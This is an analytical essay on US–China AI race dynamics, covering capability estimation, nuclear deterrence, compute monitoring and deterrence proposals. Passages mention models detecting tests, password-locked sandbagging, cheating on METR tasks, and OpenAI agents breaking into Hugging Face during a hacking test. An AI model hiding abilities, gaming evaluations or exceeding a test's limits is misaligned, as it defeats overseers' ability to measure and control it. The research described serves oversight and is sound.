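Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy can produce concessions when it hides weakness. The German air displays of 1938 may have had this effect on France, though French ministers had other reasons to give way. Bargaining theory predicts that secrecy can cause a war when it hides strength, and Fearon's example of Japan in 1904 fits that prediction.

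For racing, there is better historical evidence that secrecy makes governments arm against threats that don't exist, as the United States did against a German atomic bomb and the supposed missile gap. In RAND's model of a race to AGI, a government facing high shared costs should accelerate if it believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is accelerating. If surveillance that would detect 60 percent of accelerated programmes finds nothing, that chance falls to 29 percent, just low enough for the government to hold back.

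The opposite effect, in which states take more risks because they know how close the race is, appears so far only in models. Neither Armstrong and colleagues' formulas nor the opposing effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe shows how often real governments would cut safety for this reason. The missile gap does not test this effect, because the Americans wrongly believed they were behind.

Secrecy can either prevent or provoke an attack. A government can't attack a programme it doesn't know about, which helped to protect Iraq's enrichment work in the 1980s. This protection can end abruptly, as it did for Syria's reactor. Partial secrecy, when a government suspects a programme but can't find it, may provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro's model clearly explains why, but the only prominent case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which historians can explain in other ways.

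Espionage may reduce the temptation to attack, because a state that can steal its rival's work has less to fear from it. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project to build superintelligent AI would therefore face a dilemma, because the United States would not keep its lead if China could steal the results, and China would have a stronger reason to attack if it could not. They assume that such AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

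Simulated AI races suggest that theft may not prevent attacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players took the roles of governments and AI companies. Players very often stole each other's AI models or research secrets, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. The losing side still often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The findings come from the reflections of three facilitators, and a player who orders an attack risks much less than a president would.

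## What a state can and cannot see of a rival's AI

To judge the threat from a rival's AI, a government must estimate which systems the rival has, what they can do and how useful they would be in a war. It has less evidence for each of these estimates than for the one before. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they describe current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

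### Which systems the rival has

AI hardware is fairly easy to count. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government can track orders and shipments, and its satellites can photograph data centres with their cooling plants and power lines. Suppose each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A site that draws 150 megawatts can then run about 100,000 chips. But the power use doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

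The number of chips is also a poor guide to the quality of the models, because algorithms and training methods can make up for a large difference in hardware, and companies keep many of them secret. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148.2, although Epoch estimates that training it took only about 9 percent as much computing as training GPT-5. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computing speculative, and it gives no such estimate for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

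Outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it, either as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, or as a *closed* model, which is available only through the developer's own service. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but a foreign government could not run the model or give it a military problem. Epoch also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no overall score for it. Both companies wanted people to know about their work, and outsiders would have even less information about a model that a company or an army kept secret.

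Spies can fill some of this gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American companies probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical work. If so, Chinese officials may know much more about American AI than the public does. But Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials could receive accurate reports and discount them, as the British Cabinet did with the Air Staff's figures in 1935.

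### How far behind the open models are

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use them to judge how far China is behind the United States. In May 2026, Epoch estimated how far open models had lagged behind closed ones since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model available was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher.

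The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

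Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of the hacking lag, six to seven months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer overall lag for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4. CAISI used nine tests, two of which had questions developers could not have trained on.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall scores of the best open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
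| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 in five fields, including hacking and mathematics | about 8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes Epoch and CAISI for running coding tests in a simple, standardized setup rather than in the software that developers train their models to use.

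News reports can be further off than any of these estimates. In July 2026, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, an Axios article, reported that Moonshot's newest model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its first place in a test of front-end coding (programming what users see). CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to write software exploits. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability was unusually uncertain because it came from a single test with 41 tasks. Both results may be right, since a model can be ahead in front-end coding but behind in hacking.

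These figures compare released models, and companies hold models back for different lengths of time, so none of the figures measures the gap between the two countries' best systems. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released four months earlier. If the American company held its model for three months before release and the Chinese company held its own for one, the real gap is six months. If the American company held its model for one month and the Chinese company for five, there is no gap.

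The comparison of open and closed models also leaves out China's closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. The results also do not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### What a test score measures

A model's test score depends partly on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard setup in September 2026, and 99.9 percent on the same day in a setup with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works.

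The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models because every model gets the same setup. An intelligence analyst might care more about the higher figure, because a rival's armed forces would use the best setup they could build. A government that tests a foreign model in its own laboratory may never find that setup. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

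Testers also have to decide what counts as success. The research organization METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. That is a factor of about 25, slightly more than the error in Britain's forecast of deaths per ton of bombs.

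Tests also quickly become too easy. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Once two models both solve nearly every problem, the test can't show which is better. Similarly, METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't distinguish well between the strongest models, which are the ones a rival government most wants to know about.

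Some models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, test results could make a rival look weaker or stronger than it is. A developer could also hide a model's abilities. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. They could often restore the hidden ability by training the model further on a few good examples. A foreign government would need the model's weights to do this, and without them it would have much less chance of discovering the hidden ability.

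Even a fair score may not predict how a model would perform in a real operation. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The RAF's 1937 bombing trial had the same weakness, because nobody fired back. When a model gets stuck halfway through the simulated attack, AISI can't always tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for a military forecast because human operators could help with the plan but might not be able to supply the skill.

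### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a government that knew exactly what its rival's AI could do would still have to work out whether that ability could decide a war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a more testable definition, in which the holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so.

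Between nuclear powers, much depends on the *second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Pimpale lists three ways an attacker could defeat it: killing or paralysing the leaders who would order retaliation, destroying the weapons they would use, or protecting its own population so well that retaliation no longer mattered.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that advanced AI might give a state one of two levels of advantage over its rivals. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure, but they would keep their nuclear deterrents. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents too. AI might reveal where submarines are, find every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived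 a first strike. They also allow for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. More broadly, they argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so its sole owner could develop many new weapons before its rivals had developed one.

Fearon, whose bargaining model appears above, disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. To end that safety, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

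A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country keeps 50 nuclear weapons in separate hiding places and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. If the country hides 200 weapons separately, the chance rises to 87 percent. The attacker also can't be sure the true figure is 99 percent. If it is 95 percent, about ten of the 200 weapons will survive.

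The weapons' chances of surviving an attack would not be independent if one failure could disable many of them at once, which makes attacking the command system more attractive than hunting for each launcher. Fearon replies that states can isolate command systems from outside networks and rely on printed codes. He adds that disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

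Fearon also thinks the defender has many ways to respond. It can add decoys and move its launchers at random, since even a superintelligent computer can't predict a coin toss in a closed room. If the oceans become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't reach them. If missile defences become nearly perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into enemy cities in advance. Worry about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Some of these responses would preserve deterrence but make accidents or theft more likely, and Fearon accepts that the new arms race could be dangerous.

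His argument is strongest if the defender notices the threat and has time to respond. If AI made submarines easy to find and the attacker kept this secret, as the United States once kept its submarine tracking secret, the defender might not know it had anything to fix. Moving a submarine force to a lake would also take years. But the attacker would need time too. As Fearon points out, a brilliant design still has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before it is a working weapon. Each step gives the defender another chance to learn about it.

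Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, tentatively agree with Fearon in their 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. They regard the second strike as the central question about AI and military power, because a state that could remove its rivals' ability to retaliate would have unrivalled means to threaten and coerce others. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could undo mutual deterrence.

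The two sides disagree partly about what one may assume AI can do. Fearon objects that if we assume it can do anything the laws of physics allow, it can defeat every countermeasure and no policy is worth discussing. This is a fair objection to vague talk of wonder weapons, and he has plausible replies to the specific weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. He can't rule out a weapon that nobody has imagined, but Hendrycks and colleagues have no way to show that one is likely. On present evidence, a reliable disarming strike against a large, well-hidden nuclear force looks improbable.

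That conclusion doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and it applies only partly to places that a nuclear power might not risk its own cities to defend. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses AI will favour defenders overall. An AI advantage could decide a war over Taiwan without threatening the survival of China or the United States.

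In the same volume, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese warhead, but he thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers the related danger that beliefs about AI's progress will affect how much risk states take when they add AI to their nuclear forces. A government that overrates AI could fear its rival's systems too much and trust its own too much.

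### Comparison with the bomber estimate

The British forecast of the 1930s and a present-day estimate of a rival's AI have similar links:

| Link | German bombers | A rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Forecast of bombers 45 percent too high | Chips and released models are countable; unreleased models are mostly hidden |
| Readiness | Only 49 percent of bombers fit to fly in August 1938 | Depends on how many copies the rival can run, and in what setup |
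| Delivery | Forecast of tons per day about three times too high | Few public data on performance against real defences |
| Effect | Forecast of deaths per ton 22 times too high | No agreed unit of military effect |
| Outcome | Collapse of morale, which the war never fully tested | Loss of the second strike, which nobody can test |

In the 1930s the British estimated the number of German aircraft fairly accurately but badly misjudged what the bombs would do. AI analysts also have trouble measuring a rival's capability. Their estimates of how far its released models lag range from about four to eight months, but that disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty about military effect. More precise test scores would therefore reduce one of the smaller uncertainties.

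The evidence for the later links is also worse than it was for the bomber. The Air Staff took its casualty rate from real air raids, though eighteen was too few. Nobody has ever tried to disarm a nuclear power, so a forecast of such an attack has to rest on simulations, and Fearon notes that it would be hard to tell whether AI had made those simulations better or more misleading.

British planners assumed that every ton of bombs would fall on a crowded district. The corresponding assumption about AI is that a model's ability will quickly turn into working weapons. Both assumptions are easy to overlook, and Pimpale mentions several reasons why the one about AI might be wrong. New weapons may need slow and expensive experiments, be hard to fit into existing forces, or fail when first used outside a laboratory.

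Whitehall's departments also took their figures from one another without being able to check them, and something similar could happen with AI. According to a remark in 80,000 Hours' interview, nuclear specialists know their own field but don't necessarily follow the latest AI research, and the reverse also seems to be true. A defence ministry could easily combine an AI laboratory's most confident forecast with a nuclear planner's worst case, though neither the laboratory nor the planner would endorse the result.

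The bomber estimate is less useful for predicting the direction of the error. Britain overestimated Germany, but a government could just as easily underestimate a rival's AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent. An analyst who still relied on that figure in September would have underestimated the best score by a factor of more than 100.

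### Chip counts, shared tests and inspectors

*Compute monitoring*, which means tracking chips and the data centres that use them, is one of several proposals for making AI easier to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching shipments, keeping inventories and adding location reporting to chips. They want this mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but two rivals could use the same records to check on each other. The records would show how much computing power a state has, and perhaps whether it is concentrating chips for a very large training run, but not its algorithms or what a finished model can do.

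A small gap in the records could also hide enough chips to train a leading model. Suppose a rival has a million chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. If each of the missing 50,000 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the owner can use 40 percent of that, they could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is more than twice Epoch's rough estimate for training GPT-5, and about 27 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. By contrast, inspectors who found 95 percent of a country's bombers could be fairly confident about the rest of its air force.

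Under *shared evaluations*, governments would agree on tests and exchange the results. CAISI and AISI already do this as allies, and their joint work on Kimi K3 shows that they can test a Chinese model once it is available. If China and the United States used the same tests and setups, they would at least stop arguing over figures that are not comparable. Keeping the questions secret would make training for the test less useful. But each side would still choose which models to submit, and could submit a weaker one or train a model to hide what it can do. The choice of questions could also reveal which attacks a government fears most.

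Outside inspectors with access to a laboratory could see much more. They could examine unreleased models, read training records and interview staff. They could also check whether a model does better after further training, which would help to expose hidden abilities. They would not see a laboratory that the state had kept secret, and they might not learn how the army was using a model outside the laboratory.

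Inspections can also reveal secrets to a rival, and AI makes this problem worse. Someone with full access to a model's weights could copy the whole system, whereas an inspector who learns how a bomber works still doesn't have a bomber. States could limit this risk by letting inspectors only question a model on a guarded computer, but the inspectors would then see less. Delaney mentions a more unusual option for people who want the United States and China to be able to restrain each other. American companies could stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that foreign spies could see what they were building. This would need no treaty, but criminals and other governments might get in too.

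Vaynman and Volpe, in the same volume as Fearon, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI because they think it has both of the features they find make a technology hard to inspect. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable through distinct hardware, watermarks or special safety protocols. If it worked, a government could tell which of its rival's systems were military, but not how good they were. The marks would also be of little use if a state could secretly use an unmarked civilian model for military purposes.

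All these measures deal with what the rival has or can do, but none would show whether its AI could find a submarine in wartime, which the rival may not know either. A government can learn more about this by testing its own forces. It can use its best sensors and software to search for its own submarines, and have its own hackers attack a copy of its command system. If the searches or attacks succeed, the government has found a weakness it can fix, even if it has learned nothing about the rival's laboratories. Failure is less informative, because the rival might have better tools.

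## How governments may respond to a rival's AI

A government's response to a rival's AI will depend on what its leaders believe, and their speeches are poor evidence of that. A leader may exaggerate a race to win votes or funding, or avoid the subject while racing in secret. Spending, trade policy and secrecy are better evidence, because governments sacrifice more by acting on a belief than by announcing it.

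### What leaders say and what they do

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else.

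Taken literally, Trump's slogan describes a decisive capability, but it could just as easily be about market share. Katzke and Futerman observed at the end of 2024 that the commission's proposal had barely affected American military or industrial policy. Most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

American actions since then have been mixed. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting AI chips and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A president who was sure that superintelligence would settle the contest would have a strong reason not to let his rival buy these chips. He might still allow the sales if he thought they kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips, or if he cared more about the revenue.

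The evidence on China also counts against an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. They think all of this would be unlikely in a real race.

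This is good evidence about projects that outsiders can see, but weaker evidence about a hidden military programme, since a government running one would also avoid boasting about it. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

American companies also have an interest in the idea of a race. OpenAI has argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States against China. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people promoting the race believe in it and others deliberately exaggerate the threat. The RAF of the 1930s similarly had privileged information about a threat that also justified its budget.

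Chinese analysts may not separate these companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. These military writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. If Chinese officials still think this way, a company's boast about its newest model could alarm them as much as a statement from the Pentagon would.

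The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, American officials announced both a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term, but a Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange is due by November. Agreeing to talk commits the two governments to little, so it reveals little about what either leader believes, but an incident channel could be useful whatever they believe.

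### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build AGI, but they set out the argument for it, which rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and some other country is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that holds back risks domination by a rival.

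Advocates also answer the objection that racing is unsafe by arguing that researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and that those systems could do some of the research themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential case for racing in 2024, argued that a healthy lead would also give the United States time to be careful. On this view, a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but if it were level with its rival, even a week's delay would be too long.

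Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff according to advocates of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff when both countries race because mutual racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff when only one country races because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. That advantage might require being many steps ahead, and the rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its work. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

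The revised numbers barely support that conclusion. A country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

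If we treat the revised numbers as real payoffs, we can work out how large that effect has to be. Let *a* be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and *h* the chance that it races if this country holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*a* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*h*, so holding back is better if *h* is less than two thirds of *a*. If the rival is certain to race when this country does, holding back has to reduce that chance to below two thirds. This seems achievable if China isn't yet racing and would start mainly out of fear. It would be much harder if China had its own reasons to race, as Germany did to rearm.

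### When the winner can't control what it built

A country that wins a race to superintelligence may be unable to control the result. Rendall and colleagues count this as a third danger of racing, along with losing the race and provoking a war. Building too many bombers would not have posed this danger to Britain, which could have left them in their hangars.

The difficulty is known as the *alignment problem*. Developers train an AI system partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system with the wrong goal might behave well until it is in use and then do something its developers never intended. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a capable system could resist human control without being hostile to people.

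Current AI systems already break rules in pursuit of rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had failed to keep its agents within the limits of a test, though this was far from losing control of a superintelligence. Researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

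Racing leaves less time to work out how to make AI systems safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. Those tests are of little use if the developer won't stop when a system fails them.

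Katzke and Futerman reply most directly to the advocates of racing, because they accept the main premise that superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces. They argue that losing control of such a system would be catastrophic for the country that built it. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could keep up, and sudden improvement would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, a few officials or executives would have the means to overthrow their own democracy.

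This argument also undermines the idea of using a lead to take more time over safety. A rival that believes it is losing has a reason to attack. It may hold off if it thinks it can still win, but then the race must be close and the leader has no time to spare. A lead large enough to allow caution could therefore provoke a war.

A government might race to build superintelligence even though it knows it could lose control of it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They think a Chinese superintelligence would be at least as bad as losing control, so they judge it prudent to go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in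 a million. The 10 percent risk in the example is more than 30,000 times as high.

The same leaders would hold back if an inspection could convince them that the chance of a Chinese programme was only 5 percent. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, a coordination game like RAND's high-cost race. Their printed payoffs don't match this description, apparently because two entries are swapped. If those entries are switched back, each side gets 10 when both hold back, 2 when it races alone, 1 when both race and 0 when it holds back alone.

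With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If the payoff from mutual restraint were only 3, that chance would have to be above 50 percent. The required trust therefore depends on how large an advantage mutual restraint has over a race, and advocates of racing dispute the size of that advantage.

Rendall and colleagues suggest a form of cooperation that needs less trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share without helping the rival in other ways, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an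 army.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stop the race through *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack as a last resort. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War's nuclear standoff, and they think a similar standoff over AI already exists by default.

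One argument starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other countries' survival whether or not the rival controlled it. Other governments would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they expected the rival to lose control of it. The argument also assumes that spies could discover such a project and that disabling it would be much easier than protecting it. On these premises, if all governments understood this, none would start a project that it expected its rivals to wreck.

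Under nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates for an attack that has already happened and is hard to miss, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it must act before the danger exists, based on its judgement of what is going on inside a rival's computers. MAIM is in effect a standing threat of preventive attack, so imperfect surveillance creates the same problems for it as for preventive attack itself.

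A government that threatens to attack a rival's AI project could act on a false alarm. Suppose the rival has twenty large data centres, one of which houses the project. Surveillance has a 90 percent chance of flagging that site and a 5 percent chance of flagging each of the others. On average, it will flag a wrong site about as often as the right one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government could attack the wrong place, especially once its rival had begun to hide its work.

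Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. They also suggest that AI systems could protect a site's secrets by inspecting it and reporting only whether it complied, though they call this speculative. Inspectors would still need to know which projects count as a bid for dominance. That is harder to recognize than a nuclear test, because an AI company can improve its models month by month without an obvious moment at which they become intolerable.

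It is also unclear whether sabotage would work for long. Important projects will probably get better security as the stakes rise, and AI may help provide it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even in wartime. Better algorithms and chips would also let a rival use smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that fortifying a very large data centre would take years and cost a great deal, and that rivals could interfere before it was finished. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

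The risk of war would rise if quieter forms of sabotage stopped working, since military attack would then be the only way to carry out the threat. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means and to build data centres far from cities. These measures would help only if leaders on all sides held the same view of AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, they "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A leader who sees a new data centre as an ordinary business investment won't expect an attack on it and may treat one as unprovoked aggression.

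Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nonetheless think the idea deserves further study, because deterrence could buy time for safety research and an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk.

The claim that MAIM is already the default is harder to accept. Several American companies say they want to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and the supposed threat of sabotage has not dissuaded them. Perhaps foreign governments don't yet see these projects as bids for dominance. If so, MAIM is a prediction about what governments would do once convinced, rather than a description of what they do now.

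### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash are far less worried about preventive attack than Hendrycks and colleagues are. They think an attack is unlikely, but more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than if it is trying to prevent one.

A state that is behind in AI has several reasons to wait rather than attack. It has not seen the rival's superintelligence, which may never work, and it may not know where to strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

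A state that already has the system knows what the system can do, so it has less doubt about what a rival's version would mean. It may also expect to win a war. Suppose war reduces a state's payoff by 0.6 a year. In the earlier bargaining model, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning should then never attack. But if its monopoly on the system raises that chance to 90 percent, and the chance will fall to 50 percent if the rival catches up, it should attack when it is more than 26 percent sure that the rival will catch up.

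If neither side has a lead in AI, no large shift in power is coming, so there is less to gain from attacking. A state with an AI monopoly might also be able to stay ahead without attacking, for example by restricting exports or improving its own AI faster. Its rival's nuclear weapons could still deter it from attacking.

Rendall and colleagues accept most of the reasons for doubt but describe two ways war could still plausibly start. In the first, a government sees clear evidence that its rival's AI has begun to improve itself very rapidly, and might then risk nuclear war to avoid being left permanently behind. The second involves Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war, even if neither side had planned to attack the other's data centres.

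### Conceding to an AI leader

Scholars have written much less about appeasing a country that leads in AI than about racing or attacking it, perhaps because much of the work is addressed to the United States, which expects to lead. Yet some plans for racing assume the loser will concede. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected the United States to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government.

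A country that was behind could accept the leader's rules for AI, give way in a territorial dispute or abandon its own programme in exchange for a share of the benefits. As in 1938, the case for conceding is strongest if the leader's demands are limited or its advantage will soon pass. But if the leader's AI helps to build better AI, the gap may grow, and the time gained by conceding would then benefit the leader.

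The risk of appeasement also depends on what a country concedes. A trade concession may barely affect its future strength, whereas surrendering its chips or its research programme would make the next demand harder to resist. The United States faces this problem over Taiwan. If it gave up the island to avoid a war, China could gain the factories that make the most advanced chips, much as Germany gained the Czech fortifications.

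A government will find it hardest to give in to a rival with more advanced AI if it thinks its survival is at stake, because survival can't be partly conceded. For a peaceful concession to be possible, the rival would have to convince the government that its demands stop short of domination.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They define *restraint* as a policy of not threatening other countries' survival even if American AI made such threats easy. Restraint differs from giving up the AI or sharing it so that nobody gets ahead. They do not claim that restraint is the best way to avoid a preventive war, only that governments should consider it.

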